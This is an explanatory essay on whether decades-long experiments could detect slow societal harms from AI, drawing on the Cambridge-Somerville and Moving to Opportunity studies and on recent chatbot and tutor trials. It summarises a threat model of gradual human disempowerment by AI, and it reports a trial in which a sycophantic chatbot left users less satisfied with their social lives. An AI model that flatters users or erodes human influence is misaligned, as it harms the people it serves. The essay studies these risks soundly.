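# Can decades-long social experiments detect slow societal harms from AI?

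## What is a slow harm, and what would count as detecting one?

A slow societal harm is damage to people's abilities, to institutions or to the distribution of power that builds up over years and is hard to see in any one month. Researchers in several fields now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) is causing such harm. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report, written by 40 scientists, describes the path from individual use to outcomes for a whole society as poorly understood, and the existing evidence as snapshots such as engagement figures and case studies.

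Social scientists can study effects that take years to appear. They either assign people or places to different conditions or pick a group and leave it alone, then follow everyone for a long time. Some of these studies have run for decades, and one proposed study of AI would run for a hundred years. Whether such a study could reveal a slow harm from AI depends first on what the harm is supposed to be.

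### Three candidates, and the difference between harm and change

One possible slow harm is to cognition, because a person who hands a mental task to a machine gets less practice at it. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls effects that appear only with prolonged use, or grow with it, "longitudinal effects". Its examples include cognitive deskilling, the loss of a mental skill through over-reliance on technology, and it cites satellite navigation as an earlier case in which a tool could weaken a specific skill. The evidence for AI is still new, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers to early signs that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny.

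Institutions could also decay. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) considers public officials who use AI to help allocate welfare benefits or look for tax fraud. These officials remain accountable for their decisions but may lack the knowledge to judge the system's output, and when they have a backlog of cases, a thorough review looks like a delay. If they accept the output without thorough review for years, their office may end up with nobody who can explain or correct its decisions, even if no single decision is scandalous. Smuha sees this as a threat to the rule of law.

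The candidate that concerns power is more speculative. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI came to supply most of the revenue and do most of the work, that reason would weaken. Their precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its people. They add that the shift could be hard to notice, since economic growth, low crime and efficient public services are all compatible with citizens losing influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes the feared result as a drift in which institutions "slowly cease to serve human interests".

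In each of these cases, change is much easier to show than harm. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out that advice is often meant to change what people believe or do, and that an assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely. They therefore want studies to name the adverse outcome and then examine how it relates to AI use. Smuha borrows a usable test from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest. Pupils who no longer memorise spellings have changed, but they are harmed if they can no longer tell a sound argument from a bad one, because they need that ability. A tax office that replaces clerks with software has also changed, and the harm begins when a citizen can no longer get a reason for a decision or have a mistake corrected.

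The United States holds 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China holds another 15%, according to the United Nations panel. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that such concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. Someone who alleges permanent disempowerment has to explain how the resulting influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

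### The missing comparison

Claiming that AI has damaged a society means comparing that society with the one that would have existed without AI, which nobody can observe. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) cites Paul Holland's term for this difficulty, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Every person, school or country has several possible outcomes, but we can observe only one of them.

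Duflo, Glennerster and Kremer (2006), in *Using Randomization in Development Economics Research*, explain it with textbooks. At any given time a school either has them or does not, so nobody can see what the books did for that particular school. Comparing the school with its own past seldom helps, because other things will have changed as well. Researchers can still estimate an average effect if they find a good comparison group, meaning people, schools, towns or countries that show what would have happened without the treatment. ("Treatment" is the general word for whatever a study examines, whether it is a drug, a textbook or a chatbot.)

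A poor comparison group can turn a harm into an apparent benefit. Suppose that schools which choose to buy an AI tutor average 70 points on a reasoning test, and schools without one average 68. The tutor seems to help. But suppose also that the buyers are schools with unusually keen parents, and that their pupils would have averaged 73 with no tutor at all. Then the arithmetic is:

observed difference (+2) = effect of the tutor (−3) + selection bias (+5)

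Selection bias is the difference that would have existed between the two groups anyway. Duflo and colleagues show that any simple comparison combines the treatment effect with this bias. The 73 is a counterfactual that nobody observes, so researchers usually cannot tell how large the bias is or even its direction.

Three study designs try to get round this, and each rests on an assumption.

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. Researchers must assume that one participant's treatment does not affect another's outcome and that the treatment is the same for everyone who gets it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out both assumptions formally.

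In a cohort study, researchers follow a group of people over time and record their exposures and outcomes without assigning anyone to an exposure. They must assume what *Causal Inference* (2025) calls "no unmeasured confounding", which means that they have measured everything that influences both whether people use AI and how those people would fare.

In a natural experiment, events outside the researcher's control expose some people and not others in a nearly arbitrary way, as when one province bans AI tutors and its neighbour does not. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* recommends using them to study very long-term outcomes and irreversible national policies. Such studies must assume that the exposed and unexposed groups would have fared alike without the exposure. *Natural Experiments*, an overview of the method in public health, treats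 failures of that assumption as a key challenge.

### A trial of an AI tutor

An imaginary trial can illustrate most of the remaining terms. Researchers choose 50 of 100 schools by lottery to receive an AI tutor, and the other 50 carry on as before. For ten years, the researchers test the pupils' reasoning without letting them use AI during the tests. Statisticians call this cluster randomisation because the lottery selects whole schools rather than individual pupils.

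Some schools will not follow their lottery assignment. Suppose 30 of the 50 tutor schools use the tutor heavily and their pupils end up 5 points worse off, while the other 20 leave it switched off and lose nothing. The average loss across all 50 is 3 points. This is the intention-to-treat effect, the difference between the groups as the lottery formed them, whether or not schools followed their assignment. The average includes the 20 schools that never used the tutor because they probably differ from the other 30 in other ways too, and dropping them would bring back selection bias.

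A trial with few schools could miss a loss of 3 points, because schools differ in many other ways and those differences can hide the effect. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A trial with 80% power for a 3-point loss would miss a real loss of that size one time in five. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find. Researchers often express such effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary, so that they can compare results from different tests. Power matters a great deal in studies of harm, because a small trial that finds no harm may have had little chance of detecting any.

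Pupils in the comparison schools can still use chatbots on their phones. If they do so every evening, the trial is contaminated, meaning that members of the comparison group are also using the treatment. In the extreme case, both groups use AI equally and both lose 5 points, so the difference between them is zero.

Interference occurs when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Vaccines are the standard example, since a person's risk of infection depends partly on whether their neighbours are vaccinated. In the tutor trial, interference could affect comparison pupils who never use AI, because employers might grow suspicious of all school essays in the region once pupils at the tutor schools hand in machine-written ones. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* that AI is especially prone to interference, because one person's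 use can alter what an algorithm shows to others. They also see a problem with chatbots that adapt to each user, since two pupils with the same tutor may receive rather different treatments. They distinguish personal use from ambient exposure, which is contact with AI through institutions, media and other people. For example, someone who has never used a chatbot may still have an insurer that uses AI to decide claims.

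Finally, some pupils will move away, drop out or stop answering letters before a later measurement. This loss of participants, called attrition, does the most damage when some kinds of pupils are more likely to leave than others. If the pupils who fared worst with the tutor are the most likely to leave, the tutor will look harmless when only the remaining pupils are measured. Mitchell and colleagues list attrition among the practical difficulties of trials that ask people to talk to a chatbot on a schedule over several weeks, and a ten-year study gives participants far more time to leave.

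### What "detect" requires

To detect a slow harm from AI, researchers must distinguish an effect from chance and attribute it to AI, early enough to matter.

Chance is the most familiar of these hurdles. *Introduction to randomized evaluations*, a guide from J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, notes that any two villages will differ somewhat even when they are assigned to groups at random. As the number of villages grows, the groups become more alike, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how likely it is that chance produced the remaining difference.

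Harm is harder to attribute to AI outside a trial. If reasoning scores fell for twenty years, the cause could be AI, but it could also be school budgets, phones or a change in who takes the test. The direction of causation can also be unclear. Li and colleagues describe a user who becomes more isolated while talking to an assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have led the person to the assistant, or both. Li and colleagues reasonably insist that such difficulties are not evidence that the risk is absent, though the difficulties don't show that it is present either.

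Detection also has to come while there is still time to act. When the United Nations (2026) released the panel's findings, it warned that governments need evidence to regulate AI but may have lost the chance to act by the time the evidence is clear. How much time there is depends on the harm. An adult whose reasoning has weakened from disuse can perhaps recover it with practice, but Kulveit and colleagues fear a loss of human influence that would be effectively irreversible, so proof after the fact would be of little use. Detecting a harm early also conflicts with detecting it reliably, because a harm that accumulates is easiest to tell from chance at the end of a long study, when it is largest but knowing about it is least useful.

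### Harm to the user, to other people and to a society

Even if a flawless tutor trial showed that pupils with the tutor reason worse at eighteen than pupils without it, the result would support only the claim that AI harms the person who uses it.

A separate claim is that AI harms people around the user, who might include a classmate who has lost a study partner or a patient whose doctor relies on a diagnostic tool. To test this claim, researchers have to measure those other people. Interference complicates a study of the tutor's effects on its own users, but here it is the effect researchers want to measure.

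The claim that AI's spread harms a society is different again. Smuha distinguishes this kind of harm from collective harm, which is the sum of harms to individuals. Her example is a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. The collective harm is the sum of the wrongs to each person the system discriminates against. But everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and the sum leaves out damage to that interest. Multiplying the tutor trial's 3 points by the number of pupils in the country would give at most a collective harm.

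AI could also harm a society without harming individual users. Suppose AI can help any job applicant write a better letter. An applicant who uses it gains an advantage when the others write unaided. But if all of them use it, employers may learn nothing from the letters and may fall back on personal connections. One person adopting a technology can therefore have the opposite effect from everyone adopting it.

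The distinction matters in practice because much existing law focuses on harm to individuals. Heidi Lund, a trade policy adviser at Sweden's National Board of Trade, says in the board's *Collective Societal Risks* that European Union rules concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and so leave out the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

The claim about a society also gives researchers the fewest cases to compare. J-PAL's guide gives monetary policy as an example of something randomisation cannot test, because a central bank sets one policy for the whole country, which leaves a sample of one and no counterfactual. A country where AI has reached nearly every school, employer and ministry presents much the same difficulty, no matter how many of its pupils take part in a trial.

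## Have decades-long social experiments detected harm before?

Researchers have followed the participants in some randomised trials for decades, and in one famous case they found a harm that two earlier checks had missed. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in the 1930s and still continues, tested a counselling programme for boys. Criminologists have long cited it as a warning that a well-meant programme can harm people in ways that show only in middle age, although the evidence for this harm is weaker than the study's reputation suggests.

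### A counsellor for every other boy

Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician who taught medicine and social ethics at Harvard, founded the study in 1935. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) reports that he was appalled by research showing that 80% of former inmates of a Massachusetts reformatory reoffended. He wanted to reach boys before they got into trouble. His method, which he called "directed friendship", gave each boy a paid counsellor who visited about twice a month, tutored him in reading and arithmetic, took him on trips, encouraged him to go to church and summer camp, and advised his family.

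Local schools referred most of the boys, who were between 5 and 13 and lived in working-class districts. Cabot's team included boys whom teachers rated "average" as well as "difficult", so that taking part would not mark a boy as a delinquent. Psychologists rated 650 boys on 142 characteristics, including health, temperament and discipline at home, and sorted them into pairs of similar boys. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor, and the other received no special services.

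The assignment had minor flaws. The staff matched eight boys after the programme had begun, and they put brothers in the same group instead of tossing a coin for each. In 1942 wartime shortages, including petrol rationing, forced them to shrink the study to 253 pairs, or 506 boys. Whenever they dropped a boy with a counsellor, they also dropped the boy paired with him, which kept the two groups comparable. The boys had spent an average of 5.5 years in the programme when it ended in 1945.

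### Nothing in 1948, nothing in 1956

In 1948, Edwin Powers, then the study's director, and Helen Witmer checked court records for all 325 original pairs of boys. They found that 96 of the counselled boys and 92 of the comparison group had appeared in court. The counselled boys had also faced more charges, 264 against 216, but chance could easily have produced both differences.

In 1956 William and Joan McCord followed up the 253 remaining pairs, who were then aged between 22 and 30. More counselled men than controls had been convicted of a serious crime (107 against 95), but the counselled men had fewer convictions in total (315 against 344). About a tenth of all participants had become alcoholics, with no significant difference between the groups. At this point the costly programme appeared to have had no effect.

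Joan McCord began looking for the men in 1975, when they were in their forties. Her team used telephone directories and state records, and it helped that 78% of the men still lived in Massachusetts. Her research assistant Richard Parente described one search on Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*. A man's relatives had said that he died in a car accident in Canada, but McCord would not close the case without documents. Parente eventually found a recent motor vehicle record and interviewed the man in a bar. His family had disowned him when he went to prison and considered him dead. If McCord had accepted their account, the study would have recorded a false death and lost track of a man with a prison record. By 1979 she had found records for 494 of the 506 men.

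The counselled men were worse off. They were significantly more likely to show symptoms of alcoholism or signs of mental illness, to have a stress-related disorder such as high blood pressure, and to have died before the age of 35. They held less prestigious jobs. Among men with at least one conviction, the counselled men were more likely to have two or more. McCord had expected to find benefits, and the results surprised her so much that she redid the analysis from scratch.

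But about two-thirds of the men who answered her questions said that the programme had helped them. Parente remembered men telling him, unprompted, that they would have gone to prison without their counsellors. They may well have believed it, but none of them could know how his life would have gone otherwise. People who say that a chatbot has made them sharper likewise can't know how sharp they would be without it.

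### Was the harm real?

Several things support McCord's result. A coin toss decided who got a counsellor, and she relied heavily on official records of convictions, illness and death, which fond memories of the programme could not bias. She had also hoped to find the opposite. Her son, the philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, told Freakonomics Radio that the counselled men did significantly worse on all seven of the main measures, and that longer treatment was associated with more harm.

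However, McCord examined many outcomes in a fairly small group of men, including crime, drinking, health, work and marriage. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If a programme has no effect, someone who tests 20 unrelated outcomes still has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. McCord was therefore likely to find a few false alarms.

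False alarms should point towards benefit as well as harm, though. If seven outcomes were unrelated and each was equally likely to point either way, all seven would point towards harm only once in 128 times. But heavy drinking, convictions, poor health and early death tend to affect the same people, which weakens this argument. If the coin tosses had happened to give counsellors to a few more of the boys who were already heading for trouble, many of the outcomes would have been worse in the counselled group.

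There is some sign that the counselled boys started out worse off than the comparison boys. The criminologist Denise Gottfredson noted in *Deviancy training* (2010) that the comparison boys were better placed on 19 of 20 background variables, although the differences were small. The figures in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) are more mixed. Fathers were absent from the homes of 78 counselled boys and 58 comparison boys, but 19 counselled boys and 43 comparison boys had unemployed fathers.

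The finding on crime has its own weakness. McCord compared repeat offending only among men who had offended at least once, and counselling might have influenced who those men were. Because she excluded the others, the coin toss no longer guaranteed that the groups were comparable. The groups had differed much less on simpler measures. NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995) reports that 72 people in the counselled group and 67 in the comparison group had juvenile records. McCord's 1978 analysis also ignored the pairing, for reasons nobody now knows. Her second analysis, in 1981, used matched pairs, and Welsh and colleagues cite both analyses for the harmful effects. Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane have since undertaken a reanalysis focused on how much the crime result depends on how offending is measured.

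The harm would be easier to believe if there were a convincing explanation of how the programme caused it. McCord came to suspect the summer camps, where boys could win one another's approval by bragging about delinquency. Boys who went more than once later committed more crime than boys who went for a single summer. Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, still reports support for this explanation. But counsellors chose which boys to send and may have picked those already at greatest risk, as McCord and her colleagues acknowledged. The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Bad habits learned at camp should have led to more convictions in the men's teens and twenties, yet in 1956 the counselled group had fewer convictions than the comparison group.

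### Seventy-two years on

Brandon Welsh, who now directs the study, and his colleagues searched death registers, obituaries and genealogy websites between 2016 and 2018. They traced 488 of the 506 men, of whom 446 had died. In the 235 pairs with both men traced, 220 of the counselled men and 210 of the comparison men had died, a mortality ratio of 1.05. The 95% interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.99 to 1.11, which includes 1, or no difference. Welsh and his colleagues concluded that the harmful effect on mortality seen in middle age had not persisted.

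In 36 of the pairs only one man had died, and in 23 of those he was the one who had had a counsellor. This difference could be due to chance, since a fair coin tossed 36 times would give a split at least that uneven about 13% of the time.

This does not prove that the programme shortened nobody's life. By the time the men were in their late eighties, most of both groups had died, and any two groups will eventually have nearly the same proportion of deaths. How quickly the men died is a better measure. Over the whole period, the counselled men's death rate was 1.18 times that of the comparison men, with an interval of 0.98 to 1.41, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a substantial one. The number of men who had died young, at 34 for example, also could not change as the survivors aged. But the later follow-up differed in its definition of an early death, which it set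 at under 40, in its method of analysis, and in the completeness of its records.

Only 32 men died before the age of 40, 18 from the counselled group and 14 from the comparison group. The mortality ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.55 to 2.43, so counselling might have nearly halved the risk of an early death or more than doubled it. A trial of 506 people has little statistical power for an outcome that rare, even with seven decades of follow-up.

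The criminologists David Farrington and David Hawkins, commenting on the new results, suggested that the earlier harms may have been rather weak. This seems fair, since the evidence that the programme failed to help is considerably stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The follow-up to old age had not yet tested the findings on crime, drinking and mental illness.

The study still shows why a short follow-up can miss a later harm. In 1948 the participants were between 14 and 22, so hardly any were old enough to have developed heart trouble or a long-term drinking problem. Better statistics could not have revealed outcomes that had not happened yet. Effects can also change long after a programme ends. *Long-Term Follow-Ups of Criminological Experiments* (2021) reviews 20 major experiments with follow-ups of 10 to 72 years. Their effects were generally desirable and often lasted, but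 some were undesirable, and some grew or shrank over time.

### When the answer depends on age

The Moving to Opportunity experiment shows how an early result can mislead in the other direction. Between 1994 and 1998, the United States government held a lottery among about 4,600 poor families in five large cities, most of whom lived in public housing. Some won a voucher they could use only in a low-poverty neighbourhood, others won an ordinary housing voucher, and the rest received no voucher from the experiment.

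*Experimental Analysis of Neighborhood Effects* (Kling, Liebman and Katz, 2007) found no significant effect on adults' earnings four to seven years after the lottery, although many people had hoped that parents who moved would find better work. Judged by parents' earnings alone, the experiment would have seemed a failure, but adults' mental health improved and teenage girls benefited, while teenage boys fared worse on several measures.

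The youngest children did not yet have earnings to measure. Once they did, *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) linked the families to federal tax records. Children who were under 13 at the time of the lottery, and whose families used the restricted voucher to move, earned about $3,477 a year more in their mid-twenties than they otherwise would have, a gain of 31%. Only about half the families offered that voucher used it, so the average effect of being offered it (the intention-to-treat effect) was smaller, at about $1,624 a year. For children who were already teenagers, the estimates were slightly negative and too imprecise to rule out no effect.

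Chetty and colleagues think that moving house is disruptive at any age, but that younger children gain more from it because they spend more years in the better neighbourhood. For a teenager with few years of childhood left, the disruption may outweigh the gain.

Splitting a sample by age can produce false alarms, just as testing many outcomes can. But these researchers had a reason to look at age, because separate research on families moving around the United States had found that children gained more the earlier they moved to a better area. If AI affects people differently depending on when they first rely on it, a study of adults could miss harm to children, and in an average across all ages, benefits to one group could cancel out harm to another.

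### Few trials last this long

These two experiments are unusual. In *Using Randomized Controlled Trials to Estimate Long-Run Impacts in Development Economics* (2019), Bouguen, Huang, Kremer and Miguel found that researchers had followed relatively few trials in poorer countries over the long run, even though the number of trials had grown quickly since about 2000. They judged that a meaningful subset of the cash-transfer and child health programmes they surveyed could still support a long follow-up.

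Which trials get that follow-up matters as much as how many. Researchers and funders have much more reason to return to a programme that worked at first than to one that seemed to do nothing. The Cambridge-Somerville programme seemed to have had no effect for thirty years. If similar studies stop at the first disappointing result, any later harms will go unrecorded, and the remaining long studies will make such programmes look better than they are.

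Losing touch with participants is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. Bouguen and colleagues draw on the Kenya Life Panel Survey, which follows people who attended primary schools in a deworming trial that began in 1998. After a decade, many participants had left their home district, but the survey's staff still achieved an effective tracking rate of more than 80%, partly by concentrating on a random sample of the people who were hardest to find. Bouguen and colleagues also recommend using administrative records, mobile phone data and satellite images, which can make a long follow-up cheaper.

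### What an AI study would lack

Persistence and money could therefore keep an AI study going for thirty years. The older experiments also had advantages that neither can buy.

The treatments in these experiments had a definite end. Cabot's counsellors worked from June 1939 to December 1945, so when McCord compared the men in the 1970s, she knew which treatment she was evaluating. A pupil who starts using an AI tutor at ten may still be using AI at forty, but by then the original tutor will have disappeared and its successors may do quite different things. An effect measured at forty would come from a long and changing sequence of products.

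The comparison groups also went without the treatment. A boy who lost the coin toss in Somerville could not get one of Cabot's counsellors by other means, because the study employed them. Researchers running an AI trial could not control access to chatbots, so it would be much harder to keep the comparison group from using them. Researchers can sometimes find an unexposed group without a lottery, as they did with Italian commercial television, which reached some towns years before others. This requires a technology to spread slowly enough that some places go without it for a while.

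Finally, governments were already recording many of the outcomes. Massachusetts registered convictions and deaths, and federal tax files held the earnings of children who had moved house in the 1990s. Researchers could therefore measure outcomes decades later, even for people who had forgotten they were in an experiment. No comparable register shows how well adults can follow an argument, or whether a benefits office still employs someone who can explain its decisions. To know in 2050 how those abilities have changed, researchers will need someone to start measuring them now.

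## What have trials of AI use shown so far, and over what period?

Researchers have begun to measure how AI affects its users, but few studies have lasted long. The controlled studies that Mitchell and colleagues list ran for three to twelve weeks, and many trials in education are shorter still. The longest randomised trial so far appears to be a two-year test of a maths tutor in American schools, which found a small benefit. The most worrying result comes from a 30-month study of Chinese pupils, which was not randomised.

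### A month with a chatbot

Several of the listed trials concern loneliness and attachment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type or use one of two voice versions, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Over the month, average loneliness fell slightly and participants socialised slightly less with other people. But every group used the chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether either change was caused by the chatbot or by something else, such as the holidays or the season.

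People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. Participants chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these differences. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps but doesn't account for events during the month. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week would then have had more reason to feel lonely and more time to chat.

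At equal usage, people who spoke to the chatbot were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. However, the voice versions also led people to use the chatbot for longer, about six minutes a day compared with just over four for text. Comparing people who used it for six minutes a day therefore matches typical voice users with unusually keen text users, which brings back some of the selection bias that random assignment had removed.

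In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of one AI model to make five versions that differed in warmth. They ranged from a cold, formal version to one that joked, professed feelings and tried to befriend the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished.

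At first, users rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month, users of the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for future AI companionship, each by about 6 points. Warmth had no measurable effect on their emotional health (0.00 SD, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small effect over four weeks.

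In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a group without a chatbot or to one of three chatbots, which agreed with users, stayed neutral or challenged them. The chatbot users discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Those with the agreeable chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 SD), although they spent just as much time with other people. This result compares two chatbots, so it shows an effect of flattery but not whether people would have been better off without AI.

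Participants in these trials also used AI much less than the trials' length suggests. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. Kirk and colleagues' participants had 21 conversations of five to ten minutes, or three and a half hours at most. Somebody who confides in a chatbot for an hour every evening would pass either total within a week. The finding that warmth did not affect emotional health may therefore not apply to the heaviest users, who are the most likely to be harmed.

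### Learning with AI, then without it

The most useful trials of AI's effect on thinking skills test people after taking the AI away. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial with nearly a thousand high school pupils. It ran over four 90-minute maths sessions at a school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or neither.

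During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the comparison group, which had no AI, and pupils with the hinting version scored 127% higher. All of them then sat an exam without AI. Pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the comparison group, while those who had used the hinting version scored about the same as the comparison group.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) convert that 17% loss to 0.19 SD, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The pupils had learned less from a few practice sessions than their classmates had, but the trial does not show that they lost a skill they already had. Over a whole childhood, though, failing to acquire skills could do as much damage as losing them.

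Contractor and Reyes's own trial suggests the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They chose at random which students could use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 0.28 SD higher than the others. A week later they were still 0.21 SD ahead, although this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

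The two trials differ in how students used the tool. Most of the undergraduates who used AI asked it to explain things, and only 9% had it do the work. That group submitted highly rated essays, but when they wrote unaided a week later, they did no better than students who had never had AI. Because they chose to use AI this way, they may have been less interested in the topic to begin with. Six experiments provide better evidence because they randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same tool. Contractor and Reyes report that in four of them, encouraging learners to do more of the thinking themselves raised their later test scores.

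Contractor and Reyes calculate an average benefit of 0.19 SD (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29) across 14 randomised trials in which students took a test without AI. None of the other trials found a loss as large as the one in Turkey. The average may be too high, because several of the biggest gains come from trials with fewer than 200 students, and researchers may be less likely to publish small trials that find nothing. But an eight-week trial with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone found a gain of 0.26 SD, so small samples can't fully explain the gains. On this evidence, it would be wrong to say that using AI generally stops students from learning, at least over a few weeks.

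In a small study, Kosmyna and colleagues randomly assigned 54 adults to write essays with a chatbot, a search engine or neither, in three 20-minute sessions over four months. They recorded the participants' brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, using electroencephalography (EEG). The chatbot users were worse at quoting from the essays they had just written, and their recordings showed weaker connectivity between brain regions.

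*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that these findings concern behaviour and brain activity during the task and do not establish lasting damage. People use their leg muscles less in a lift than on the stairs, but this doesn't show that their legs have become weaker. A further session, in which participants switched conditions, was a better test of lasting effects, but only 18 people volunteered for it, and they may have differed from those who did not. Over the four months, each person in the chatbot group also spent a total of only an hour writing with AI in the three main sessions.

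### Studies that lasted longer

*One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils chosen at random spent their existing remedial maths sessions on Khan Academy, an online practice site, with help from its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The average gain over a school year was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (SD) across all pupils assigned to the programme, however much they used it, and an estimated 0.14 SD for a pupil who took part actively all year. Earlier studies of Khan Academy without AI found similar gains, so the AI tutor may have added little.

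This is reassuring about Khanmigo, which the researchers had set up to coach pupils without giving them answers, but much less so about the chatbots pupils use at home, which will write the whole assignment.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) studied that kind of use. It followed 26,811 Chinese pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 for 30 months, during which some took up AI earlier than others. It compared the change in pupils' marks after they adopted AI with the change over the same months among pupils who had not, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Adopters' homework scores rose by 18% and they finished their homework 30% faster, but within six months their marks in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Their scores fell by 18% in the high school entrance exam and by 24% in the college entrance exam, and this loss took about two years to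 reach its full size.

If AI caused these losses, a one-year trial that relied on entrance exams would have underestimated the harm. But pupils were not randomly assigned to take up AI. The design controls for fixed differences between pupils, such as ability, but it depends on the assumption that adopters' marks would otherwise have followed the same path as everyone else's. A fourteen-year-old who is losing interest in school might start using a chatbot for homework and also stop revising, and the estimated effect of the chatbot would then include the whole decline in marks.

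The technology news site The Decoder reports that pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, while those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%. This pattern could have arisen because AI did the damage or because the least motivated pupils used it most. Contractor and Reyes mention that AI users who spent as long on their homework as non-users did equally well in exams, and that the losses were concentrated among the pupils who finished fastest. This suggests that the harm came from work the pupils skipped, though the slower AI users may have been more conscientious.

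*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) deals with the problem of motivation more directly. It draws on millions of interactions with a commercial learning platform and covers nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. Students came to spend less time on the kinds of maths problem a chatbot can easily solve. A general loss of interest in maths should have reduced the time they spent on other problems too, so comparing the two helps to separate AI's influence from a change in attitude.

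In a widely reported study of working doctors, Budzyń and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish endoscopy centres introduced AI to help spot polyps. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. If the doctors had come to rely on the AI, they may have missed growths they would once have noticed. But the study included no centres that went without AI over the same period, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could also have lowered the rate.

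Other findings on skilled work are mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite research in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not. Programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar code library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose at first while their expertise gradually declined.

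Good studies remain scarce. A review described in Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* examined more than 800 studies of AI in schools and found only 20 that measured its effect on learning with a strong causal design. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covered 584 empirical papers. Only 21 concerned AI, and these relied overwhelmingly on people's own reports. People are poor judges of how they would have fared otherwise, as the men who praised their Cambridge-Somerville counsellors showed.

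There is almost no trial evidence on how AI affects institutions and power. The trials above assigned chatbots to individuals or school classes and measured marks, moods and habits. None of them gave AI to some benefits offices and not others, then checked years later whether the staff could still explain a decision. A trial of individual chatbot users also could not show whether a government had become less responsive to its citizens.

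### From three weeks to ten years

Even for individuals, a short trial reveals only the beginning of an effect. Suppose that relying on AI costs a pupil 0.02 SD of reasoning ability every half-year, and that some fraction *r* of any existing gap carries over from one half-year to the next. Then:

new gap = *r* × old gap + 0.02

If pupils never recover lost ground (*r* = 1), the gap after ten years is 0.4 SD, about twice the loss in the Turkish trial. If they recover half of it every six months (*r* = 0.5), the gap never exceeds 0.04 SD. After the first six months the gap is 0.02 SD in both cases, so a study that stopped there could not show whether the harm would become serious.

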